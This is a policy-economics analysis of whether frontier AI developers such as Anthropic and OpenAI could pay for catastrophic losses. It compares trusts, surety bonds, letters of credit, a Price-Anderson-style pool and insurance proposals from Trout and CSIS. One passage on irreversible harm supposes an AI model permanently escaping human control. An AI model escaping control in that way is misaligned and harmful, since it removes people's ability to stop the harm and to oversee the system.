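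The largest figure is for a pandemic, which Lloyd's (2024) estimates would cause an average loss of $13.6 trillion over five years, with a range from $7.3 trillion to $41.7 trillion, or 1.1% to 6.4% of world output. Lloyd's combined studies of past pandemics with COVID-19 data, scenario modelling and expert judgement. Its expected loss of $396 billion implies about a 2.9% chance of such a pandemic over five years. These estimates cover human pandemics in general. They are relevant to AI if an AI model helps someone create or release a dangerous pathogen, which is one of the cases in SB 53, but they do not show how likely that is.

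Lost output also differs from what a court would order a developer to pay. US courts generally don't let a business recover purely financial losses from a careless stranger unless the business's property was damaged or a special law allows the claim. The losses would also be spread around the world, with only $1.1 trillion of the $3.5 trillion cyberattack loss in the United States. The attackers, the payment company and its software suppliers might share the blame with the AI developer. The legal claim against one developer might therefore be a small fraction of the total loss.

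### What one developer could pay

Anthropic is the best test case because its accounts are public. If it has posted no security for the public and has the same $0.3 billion of liability insurance that OpenAI reportedly bought, the bonding gap for a loss the size of BP's is 65.8 − 0 − 0.3 = $65.5 billion.

The remaining shortfall depends on how much Anthropic could pay on its own, which the table below estimates in three ways. The cash-only estimate is $250 billion. The estimate for cash after commitments is $180 billion, which assumes that Anthropic earns no revenue for a year and pays its suppliers the $69.8 billion due in that time. The last column adds the proceeds from selling new shares to the full $250 billion, assuming the share price has halved. Selling 1.42 billion shares, as many as in November, at about $60 each would raise $85 billion, for a total of $335 billion.

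| Loss | Bonding gap | Shortfall: cash only | Shortfall: cash after commitments | Shortfall: cash and shares at half price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 threshold, $1 billion | $0.7 billion | None | None | None |
| BP's total cost, $65.8 billion | $65.5 billion | None | None | None |
| Shared agent fault, $500 billion | $500 billion | $250 billion | $320 billion | $165 billion |
| Cyberattack, $3,500 billion | $3,500 billion | $3,250 billion | $3,320 billion | $3,165 billion |
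| Pandemic, $13,600 billion | $13,600 billion | $13,350 billion | $13,420 billion | $13,265 billion |

The assumptions about Anthropic matter most for the $500 billion loss, where the shortfall ranges from $165 billion to $320 billion. They hardly matter for the cyberattack and the pandemic, since even $335 billion is less than a tenth of either loss. The insurance makes a noticeable difference only at the $1 billion threshold, where it would pay for 30% of the loss.

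Anthropic has only recently become able to pay for a BP-sized loss. At the end of 2025 it had $20.3 billion in cash, so it would have fallen about $45 billion short. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026 and still had $131 billion. It is unlikely to keep such a large share unspent. Tully expects Anthropic to need all its cash and more, partly because it has started buying its own data-centre equipment.

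The result also depends on Anthropic surviving the disaster. Suppose that customers leave, the company goes bankrupt and its suppliers lose half the value of their $682 billion in firm contracts. The suppliers would claim $341 billion alongside victims with $65.5 billion in unpaid claims. Victims would receive 250 × 65.5 ÷ (65.5 + 341), or about $40 billion, leaving a shortfall of $25 billion. For the shared agent fault, the shortfall would rise from $250 billion to about $350 billion.

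OpenAI's position is less certain and probably weaker. It raised $133 billion in March and November 2026. According to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026), it will use up $45 billion in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027. If investors have paid in the full $133 billion, that would leave $88 billion at the end of 2026 and $48 billion a year later, ignoring any cash it held at the start of 2026 and any new funding. On those figures, OpenAI could pay for a BP-sized loss today but would be $17.5 billion short by the end of 2027.

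OpenAI's plans also depend on raising much more money. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, reports that OpenAI expected to use up $278 billion in cash under the plan it showed investors in July. A disaster that frightened investors could leave the company unable to pay its suppliers before any victim had won a claim.

OpenAI had no debt in June 2026, according to *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look* (Dina, 2026), so victims would not have had to wait for secured lenders to be paid first. But its capital spending was only $46 million in a quarter, which suggests that it owns few data centres or chips that a court could order it to sell.

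### How much of the largest losses could a developer pay?

The shortfalls for the cyberattack and the pandemic apply only if one developer owes the entire loss, which is very unlikely. The share of the loss that Anthropic could pay before running out of money may be a more useful measure. The last row of the table is calculated as if a bankruptcy court gave victims the whole company, worth half its December valuation.

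| What Anthropic could use | Largest payable share of the cyberattack loss | Largest payable share of the pandemic loss |
|---|---|---|
| Cash after a year's commitments, $180 billion | 5% | 1.3% |
| Cash only, $250 billion | 7% | 1.8% |
| Cash and new shares at half price, $335 billion | 10% | 2.5% |
| The whole company at half its value, $1,100 billion | 31% | 8% |

If a court held Anthropic responsible for a tenth of the cyberattack loss, it would owe $350 billion. Its cash would fall about $100 billion short, or $170 billion short after a year's commitments. If its share were 2%, or $70 billion, it could pay in full in every row. Whether Anthropic could pay for its share of a cyberattack therefore depends much more on how courts divide responsibility than on exactly how much cash it has. No court has yet had to decide how much of a loss on this scale an AI developer owes.

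Victims might recover some of their losses from existing insurance policies. Trout notes that insurance brokers generally expected these policies, including those that businesses buy to cover their own losses, to pay for most kinds of AI harm seen so far. The developer might still have to pay, because an insurer that pays a claim can often sue whoever caused the loss. The cyber insurance market is also small compared with the losses from a systemic attack. According to Lloyd's, cyber insurers worldwide collected just over $9 billion in premiums in 2022, about 0.3% of the $3.5 trillion.

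### What a trust on BP's scale would be

BP's trust can also be scaled up to the size of today's AI companies. The fall in BP's shares that the Associated Press (2010) reported in June implies that the company was worth about $189 billion before the spill. *BP's Gulf of Mexico oil spill* (Bond, 2011) gives £122 billion, about the same amount at the exchange rate of the time. The $20 billion trust was therefore about 10.6% of BP's value before the spill.

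| Company | Valuation | Trust at 10.6% of valuation | Latest known cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $3,300 billion, November 2026 | $349 billion | $127 billion, end of 2025 |
| Anthropic | $2,200 billion, December 2026 | $232 billion | About $250 billion (estimate) |
| SpaceX | $1,900 billion, November 2026 | $201 billion | Unknown |
| Meta | $1,700 billion, end of 2025 | $180 billion | $82 billion, end of 2025 |
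| OpenAI | $1,250 billion, November 2026 | $132 billion | Unknown |

The five trusts would total about $1.1 trillion, more than 11 times the balance of all US decommissioning trusts. Funding Anthropic's trust would take nearly all of its cash, and funding Alphabet's would take almost three times the cash it held at the end of 2025.

However, BP paid its $20 billion in stages, and the fund did not cover fines and penalties, according to the company's statement in eNews Park Forest. The $5 billion due in 2010 was 2.6% of BP's earlier value. The same share would be $58 billion for Anthropic and $33 billion for OpenAI, amounts that seem much more manageable.

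The result also depends heavily on which feature of BP is scaled up. The Financial Express' *BP loses $22b in legacy of share buybacks* reports that BP had only $5 billion in cash apart from the trust, and $10 billion in bank facilities and credit lines. The trust was four times BP's cash, and the same multiple of Anthropic's cash would be $1 trillion.

BP could promise so much more than it held because its underlying earnings in 2010 were $20.5 billion, slightly more than the trust. Anthropic's operations generated $6.6 billion in cash in the first nine months of 2026. At that rate, a trust equal to one year's earnings would be about $9 billion.

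| BP's trust compared with | Ratio for BP | Equivalent trust for Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| A year's earnings | About 1 | About $9 billion |
| Valuation before the disaster | 10.6% | $232 billion |
| Cash | 4 | $1,000 billion |

The largest of these answers is more than 100 times the smallest. The comparison with earnings is probably the best guide to what Anthropic could pay from its business, and the comparison with valuation is probably the best guide to what it could raise from investors.

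### Is valuation the wrong yardstick?

Victims cannot collect a company's valuation, and it is also an unstable basis for a bond. On 17 November 2026, Anthropic expected to sell its shares for between $70 and $78, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). By 4 December they were trading at about $120. A rule that set the bond at 10.6% of valuation would have required about $134 billion at the $70 price and $232 billion 17 days later. The extra $98 billion would have reflected investors' enthusiasm, since nothing suggests that Claude had become that much more dangerous. A disaster would lower the valuation, and therefore the bond, just when victims needed the money.

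A more basic objection is that the size of a bond should depend on the harm it is meant to cover, not on the developer's value. A small developer might release a model as dangerous as Anthropic's, and a rich one might sell only harmless software. Past assurances are also a poor measure of possible harm. The Price-Anderson total, for example, rises when a plant opens, not when engineers revise their estimates of the damage. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025), which applies the nuclear example to frontier AI, similarly notes that limiting liability does not reduce the possible harm.

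Valuation measures what the owners have to lose, which is what matters for their incentives in Shavell's model. A precaution that reduced the chance of the $3.5 trillion cyberattack by one percentage point would be worth $35 billion to society. It would be worth $2.5 billion to Anthropic's owners if they expected to lose only the company's $250 billion in cash, and $22 billion if they expected to lose the whole company, worth $2.2 trillion. Counting only cash can therefore greatly understate a valuable company's incentive to be careful.

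This reply assumes the owners would lose the company. They might keep most of its value if victims could not prove what caused the attack, or if the government rescued the developer to protect its customers. Investors may also sell their shares before anyone discovers the fault, and managers may care more about beating a competitor this year than about a 1% risk.

A company can also turn its valuation into money if it sells shares early enough, as Anthropic did in November. After a disaster, a bankruptcy court can give victims shares in the reorganised company, as happened with PG&E. But PG&E's shares kept some value because its customers still needed its electricity, whereas Anthropic's customers could switch to a competitor.

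The possible harm should therefore determine how much assurance to require. A developer's valuation can only help estimate how much of that amount it could raise before an accident.

### Deaths and irreversible harm

SB 53's threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured applies even if an incident damages no property. The law does not put a dollar value on deaths, so the bonding-gap formula cannot use this threshold without first converting deaths into dollars.

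US agencies convert deaths into dollars when they assess safety rules, using a value of roughly $13 million for each death prevented. At that value, 50 deaths would be a loss of $650 million, about two-thirds of the law's $1 billion. The $13 million figure is based on what people will pay, or give up in wages, to slightly reduce their own risk of dying. Regulators can use it to decide whether a guard rail is worth building, but it does not mean that $13 million would compensate anyone for being killed. Courts award money to the surviving family, often based on the victim's lost earnings. A developer might therefore owe less if its model killed retired people than if it killed the same number of young professionals.

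Lloyd's pandemic estimate has a similar limitation because it measures only lost output. Ten million deaths, valued at $13 million each, would be a loss of $130 trillion, nearly ten times Lloyd's average loss and about as much as the world produces in a year. No bond could cover that much, and a loss of this size would also damage the assets behind the bond. A trust invested mainly in shares, as many decommissioning trusts are, would lose value in the same crisis, and an attack on payment systems could delay payments to victims even if the trust had enough money.

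The formula fails if a disaster cannot be reversed. If an AI model permanently escaped human control, people might never be able to stop the harm and calculate a final bill. If it caused human extinction, nobody would be left to make a claim. The threat of losing money could still make developers more careful, but only up to the value of everything their owners have. Owners who would lose $2.2 trillion in either case have no more financial reason to prevent a $100 trillion disaster than a $10 trillion one.

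## Could AI developers post a record bond, and what would it cost?

Anthropic could put $100 billion into a trust today, more than all US reactor owners have saved for decommissioning. The trust would cost it about $6 billion a year, roughly three-quarters of the cash its operations were generating in the first half of 2026. OpenAI would probably have to raise new money first. A third-party guarantee might cost less, but all the surety companies on the US Treasury's approved list together could not cover $100 billion within their normal limits. Six developers could split the obligation at about $16.7 billion each, but the disaster that triggered the payments could leave several of them unable to pay.

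### What a $100 billion trust would cost

A company that puts money in a trust can no longer invest it in its own business. The yearly cost is the size of the trust times the difference between the company's cost of capital (the return its investors expect) and the return on the trust. If investors expect 10% and the trust earns 4%, the cost is:

$100 billion × (10% − 4%) = $6 billion a year

At that rate, a bond would have cost Anthropic $3 billion in the first half of 2026, when its operations generated $3.9 billion in cash.

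Both rates are uncertain. Broadcom will charge Anthropic 9% on its chip notes, or 13% during a breach of the contract. The trust would cost $5 billion a year if the cost of capital were 9%, or $9 billion if it were 13%. A trust that earned 6.2%, as EDF's portfolio has, would reduce the $6 billion to $3.8 billion, but with a greater risk of losses.

The $6 billion probably overstates the cost. Investors expect 10% from an AI developer because its business is risky, but a trust full of government bonds is risky only because an accident might empty it. If the chance of that is 1% a year, an extra return of about 1%, or $1 billion, would compensate investors for the expected loss. That $1 billion is also the expected compensation to victims, which the developer ought to bear anyway. Investors cannot judge the chance of an accident well and will want to be paid for that uncertainty, so the true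 cost is probably between $1 billion and $6 billion.

Posting $100 billion might cost Anthropic little at first, because much of the estimated $250 billion it holds is probably already in safe investments that earn about as much as a trust would. It would have $150 billion left, about twice the $69.8 billion it owes suppliers in the year to September 2027. But it would run short of cash sooner and have to sell more shares. At its December valuation, replacing the $100 billion would mean selling new shares worth about 4.5% of the company.

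OpenAI may have no more than $88 billion at the end of 2026, so it could not fill a $100 billion trust from its own cash. Selling $100 billion of new shares would equal about 8% of its current valuation. It could instead pay in stages, as BP did. BP was scheduled to pay a quarter of the money in the first year, which for OpenAI would be $25 billion.

A company that must post a bond with the federal government can pledge government debt instead of buying a surety bond. The US Treasury's *Acceptable Collateral for 31 CFR Part 225* (2026) limits the collateral to debt that the US government fully guarantees, and the company must own it free of other claims. Under a similar rule for AI, a developer could not pledge its chips or its own shares, which might lose most of their value in the disaster the bond was meant to cover.

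### Would a letter of credit or surety bond be cheaper?

Financially strong companies often pay a bank 1% to 2% of the guaranteed amount each year for a letter of credit, or pay a surety 1% to 3% for a bond, but nobody has priced either for a $100 billion guarantee. The table applies these ordinary fees.

| Form of assurance for $100 billion | Assumption | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | 10% cost of capital, 4% return | $6 billion |
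| Letter of credit without collateral | 1–2% fee | $1–2 billion |
| Surety bond without collateral | 1–3% fee | $1–3 billion |
| Either promise with full cash collateral | The fee plus the cost of a trust | $7–9 billion |
| Catastrophe bonds | 10–14% payment to investors | $10–14 billion |

Collateral affects the cost most. A bank that doubted Anthropic's ability to repay might ask for the whole $100 billion in cash. Anthropic would then tie up as much money as it would with a trust, and pay a fee as well.

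Ordinary fees are also a poor guide to this risk. A surety charges a builder 1% partly because a strong builder can usually repay any claim the surety pays. An AI disaster large enough to trigger the bond might also bankrupt the developer. If the disaster had a 2% chance of happening each year and the surety recovered nothing, its expected loss on a $100 billion bond would be $2 billion a year, twice the 1% fee.

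AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) estimates that catastrophe bonds, in which investors lose their money if a specified disaster happens, could at first supply $350 million to $500 million of cover. That is at most 0.5% of the $100 billion.

### Who could stand behind the bond?

The U.S. Treasury approves the sureties that may guarantee obligations to the federal government and limits the size of bond each can normally write. The limit is normally 10% of the surety's surplus, which is its assets minus its liabilities. The limits below come from the Treasury's *List of Certified Companies* (2024).

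| Surety | Limit per bond, July 2024 | Share of a $100 billion bond |
|---|---|---|
| National Indemnity | $21.9 billion | 22% |
| State Farm Fire and Casualty | $2.3 billion | 2.3% |
| Liberty Mutual | $1.9 billion | 1.9% |
| Nationwide Mutual | $1.8 billion | 1.8% |
| All approved companies | About $57 billion | 57% |

National Indemnity, part of Berkshire Hathaway, accounts for almost two-fifths of the total. The rating agency AM Best says National Indemnity has the largest balance sheet in the insurance market and that much of its business is reinsuring other Berkshire companies. Several of those companies are also on the Treasury's list, so the $57 billion may include some capital twice.

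The limits have probably risen since 2024. Under the U.S. Treasury's *Department Circular 570* (2026), a surety may also write a bond above its limit if other companies share or reinsure the excess, or if it protects the excess in another approved way. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *28.202 Acceptability of corporate sureties* (2026) similarly allows federal agencies to accept a contractor's bond above the surety's limit only on certain conditions.

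Other insurers could add some capacity. The U.S. Treasury's *List of Admitted Reinsurers* (2026) covers companies that may not reinsure federal bonds but could back a bond for another beneficiary. A tenth of their combined surplus is about $12 billion, which would bring the total to roughly $69 billion. A new law could raise the limits for AI bonds but would not increase the insurers' capital.

National Indemnity's limit implies a surplus of about $219 billion, less than Anthropic's estimated cash, so the largest available surety may have less money to spare than the company it would guarantee. A surety could still help victims, because its money comes from other businesses and would probably still be there if Anthropic lost its customers. But a surety bond is most useful when the guarantor is financially much stronger than its client, and very few companies are much stronger than Anthropic.

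The Treasury's limits apply to each bond separately, so National Indemnity could guarantee six AI developers for $16.7 billion each without exceeding its limit. If one disaster made all six default, the insurer would owe $100 billion, almost half its surplus.

The US property and casualty insurance industry has a surplus of around $1.1 trillion, according to Trout. He estimates from premiums that this supports $30 trillion to $45 trillion of cover. Insurers can promise about 30 or 40 times what they hold because houses and cars in different places rarely suffer losses at the same time. A $100 billion AI bond would be less than 0.4% of the promised cover, but paying it in full would use 9% of the surplus. Trout's ceiling of about $20 billion for one company is therefore a much more realistic limit than the industry's total.

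US law also generally bars a national bank from lending more than 15% of its capital to one borrower, and a letter of credit counts as lending. JPMorgan Chase's loss-absorbing capacity, excluding long-term debt, is about $340 billion, so its limit would be roughly $51 billion. A group of large banks could in principle provide $100 billion, but Anthropic's credit line is only about $14.8 billion, and the letter of credit that Exxon posted after its Alaskan oil spill was $6.75 billion. A bank can exceed the 15% limit if US government debt fully secures the letter, but the developer would need to own $100 billion of that debt to secure a $100 billion letter.

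Suppliers may be more willing than insurers or banks to guarantee an AI developer's obligations. Broadcom's $29 billion guarantee of the debt financing Anthropic's chips is larger than National Indemnity's limit for one bond. But a disaster that reduced demand for AI would hurt Broadcom too, so a guarantee from Broadcom might be least reliable when victims needed it.

### A pool of six developers

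The Price-Anderson Act avoids the need for a single strong guarantor by making reactor owners pay for one another's accidents. A similar law could do the same for AI developers such as Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and SpaceX.

| | Nuclear pool | AI pool |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 95 reactors | Six developers |
| Retrospective premium for each | $158 million | $16.7 billion |
| Total | $15 billion | $100 billion |
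| Yearly instalment for each | $24.7 million | $2.6 billion |
| Collected each year | $2.35 billion | $15.6 billion |

Each developer would owe about 105 times as much as the owner of one reactor. If the pool collected the money at the same pace as Price-Anderson, each developer would pay $2.6 billion a year for more than six years. Anthropic could pay that from its current operating cash flow. OpenAI, which expects to use up $45 billion in 2026, would need its investors to pay.

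If private insurers supplied $20 billion, the six developers would need to provide the other $80 billion, or $13.3 billion each. But that assumes insurers would offer their largest amounts for a risk that many of them now exclude.

A pool of six developers would be less reliable than the nuclear pool. If the developer that caused the disaster went bankrupt, the other five would provide $83.3 billion. If a second member failed, $66.7 billion would remain. The nuclear pool loses only about 1% when one reactor's premium is missing, but it would lose about 22% if Constellation Energy, which operates 21 of the 95 reactors, failed to pay.

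The pool could ask the remaining members to make up the difference. With five left, each would owe $20 billion, and with four left, $25 billion. That protects victims as long as the remaining members are financially strong, but it might also push another weak member into bankruptcy.

Suppose each member of a $100 billion pool has a 10% chance of being unable to pay after a disaster. The table compares what would happen if members failed independently or together.

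| Pool | Average amount collected | Chance of collecting less than $80 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 95 members that fail independently | $90 billion | 0.1% |
| Six members that fail independently | $90 billion | 11% |
| Six members that all fail together | $90 billion | 10% |

Although the last two rows look similar, victims would still receive $66.7 billion if two of six independent members failed, and nothing if all six failed together.

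AI developers are more likely than most companies to fail at the same time. After a serious accident, a government might suspend similar models from every developer, and customers might stop trusting all of them. The same concerns that lowered Anthropic's share price might lead investors to abandon plans to finance OpenAI. Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft have other large businesses, so they would probably keep paying. The pool's reliability would therefore depend mostly on these companies, which may not want to guarantee their competitors.

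Posting part of the money beforehand would reduce this risk. If each of the six members put $5 billion into a trust, victims would have $30 billion even if all six failed. That is about twice the money posted in California's original wildfire fund. At the same cost of capital as before, the deposit would cost each member $0.3 billion a year.

An advantage of a small pool is that each developer would have a strong reason to watch the others, because it would pay a sixth of the cost of a competitor's accident. If better testing at one company reduced the chance of a $100 billion accident by one percentage point, each of the other five would save an expected $167 million. The equivalent saving for one reactor in the nuclear pool is less than $2 million. Competition law and trade secrets might make it hard for developers to inspect one another, so an independent inspector would probably have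 to do it.

### Trout's case for compulsory insurance

Trout first proposed a nuclear-style liability scheme for AI in a 2024 paper. Developers would be strictly liable for catastrophic accidents, so victims would not have to prove carelessness. Liability would also be exclusive, so victims would claim against the developer and not a business that used its model. In return, the law would cap the developer's liability, and the developer would have to buy insurance for that amount.

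The 2024 paper treated the judgment-proof problem as the main reason for the scheme. Trout's December 2025 paper still favours compulsory insurance but gives a different reason. He thinks neither Sam Altman of OpenAI nor Elon Musk of xAI would act much differently if his company had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for an accident, because the race against competitors drives them most.

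His argument implies that a record bond would do much more to compensate victims than to make Anthropic careful. Anthropic's owners already have a company worth $2.2 trillion to lose, and a trust funded with $100 billion from new shareholders would raise the amount at stake by only about 4.5%. A bond would do more to make a small developer with little to lose careful, if that developer could obtain one.

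In Trout's model, insurance has two opposing effects. It makes a company less careful because someone else will pay for its accidents, which economists call moral hazard. But an insurer has reasons to prevent accidents, and it can do so by charging careful clients less, inspecting them, refusing to cover dangerous practices and paying for safety research. Compulsory insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts outweigh the moral hazard.

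He expects the insurer's efforts to matter most for catastrophes. Customers notice frequent errors, so developers already compete to fix them. A precaution against a very rare disaster attracts few customers, and competitors can copy the research behind it without sharing the cost. A young company may also worry more about falling behind this year than about a disaster that will probably never happen.

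His evidence that developers neglect these risks is suggestive but limited. He cites reports of rushed safety tests, OpenAI's decision to disband the team working on the control of future superhuman AI, and a survey in which about 70% of machine learning researchers wanted safety research to have higher priority. The survey does not measure how much developers spend on safety or whether an insurer would spend the money better.

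Trout therefore proposes requiring a few major developers to insure against catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. He would like a single specialised insurer, preferably a mutual that the developers own. Because the insurer would benefit from safety research at every member, it would have more reason to pay for that research than any one developer. It would also have no rival to undercut it by accepting lower standards. He would not let developers meet the requirement through captives that insure only their owners.

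If six developers own the mutual that insures them, one disaster could hurt both its clients and its capital. Such a mutual may improve safety but still be unable to pay for a very large loss.

Trout has suggested that the government charge developers risk-based premiums for losses beyond what commercial insurers can cover. If there were a 0.1% chance each year of a disaster causing $1 trillion of harm above the insured amount, the fair premium would be $1 billion a year. The government could spend the money on safety, so the premium would work much like a tax on risk. But nobody can reliably estimate the probability of such a disaster, and if it were actually 1%, the fair premium would be $10 billion a year.

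### The CSIS plan for a federal backstop

CSIS proposes that Congress prepare, in stages, a federal backstop for catastrophic AI losses. It would have layers like those of Price-Anderson, with private money used before government money. The plan's main purpose is to let businesses keep using AI, while Trout's is to make developers more careful.

CSIS wants to start with a national database of AI incidents, modelled on aviation's confidential reporting system, to give insurers the loss records they lack. It also wants governments to license independent organisations to check how companies manage AI. Without those checks, a careless company could buy the same federally supported cover as a careful one.

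CSIS cites the US government's terrorism insurance programme as another model. Insurers must offer terrorism cover to businesses. After a large attack, each insurer pays a deductible, and the government then pays 80% of that insurer's remaining insured losses. The programme covers no more than $100 billion of insured losses in a year. If a similar programme for AI covered a $100 billion loss and insurers' deductibles totalled $20 billion, the government would pay $64 billion and insurers $36 billion.

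The government can provide callable cover on a scale that no surety could, but taxpayers would pay for it unless the government charged developers beforehand or recovered the cost from them later. A backstop for insurers would also not help victims whose losses no policy covered. Congress would probably have to require insurers to offer AI cover, as it did for terrorism.

CSIS's evidence that insurers can improve safety is mixed. US car insurers funded a research institute in 1959 whose crash tests have influenced car design for decades. On cyberattacks, CSIS says that insurers decided what corporate security looked like in practice, which is hard to reconcile with its finding that the market never developed the checks insurers needed to control the risk. AI may be closer to cybersecurity than to cars, because both the software and the threats change quickly.

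CSIS acknowledges that insurers are not democratically accountable and do not have to consider the public interest beyond their own losses. It responds that federal law has often come too late or not at all. That is a reason to use insurers alongside regulators, but a weak one for relying on insurers alone.

### Three objections to a large bond

A $100 billion bond would keep most companies out of the market. Trout reports that Cohere, a smaller developer, had revenue of about $100 million a year in mid-2025. A trust would have cost $6 billion a year, 60 times Cohere's revenue. Even Anthropic could not have posted the bond at the end of 2025, when it had $20.3 billion in cash.

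Regulators could reduce this problem by basing the requirement on what a model can do, so that a company with a harmless model would owe nothing. But a small company with a dangerous model could not pay for a disaster, so exempting it because of its size would leave the public with the risk. Price-Anderson exempts the smallest reactors from the retrospective premiums, and the federal government covers part of their liability instead. An exemption for AI start-ups would need a similar source of money. Without one, start-ups with the most dangerous models would still have to meet the requirement.

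Another concern is that the bond would take money away from safety work. AI Frontiers estimates that frontier developers spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year on safety research and compliance, a small fraction of $6 billion. A developer could cut other spending instead. Anthropic, for example, spent $5.6 billion on computing in the second quarter of 2026 alone. But if Trout is right about competition, safety research might be one of the first things developers cut.

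A regulator could instead use the bond to reward safety work. If it reduced the requirement from $100 billion to $90 billion for a developer that passed an independent inspection, the developer would save $0.6 billion a year, which might pay for its whole safety programme. The discount would have to reflect a real reduction in risk, or developers would learn to pass the inspection without becoming safer.

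The most serious objection is to limiting a developer's liability to the size of its bond. Suppose a developer could eventually pay for a $500 billion disaster, and a precaution would reduce the chance of one by a percentage point. With full liability, the precaution is worth $5 billion to the developer's owners. If the law limits liability to the $100 billion bond, the precaution is worth only $1 billion to them. The limit would make a rich developer less careful, even though victims would be more certain to receive the first $100 billion.

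Congress could require a $100 billion bond and leave the developer liable for everything above it, as Germany and Japan do for nuclear operators on a smaller scale. Supporters of a liability limit can reply that insurers will not promise an unlimited amount, but an insurance policy can have a limit even when the client's liability does not. They can also reply that developers might not accept strict liability without a limit. Developers would have less reason to agree to unlimited liability, but it would keep more of their incentive to prevent the largest disasters.
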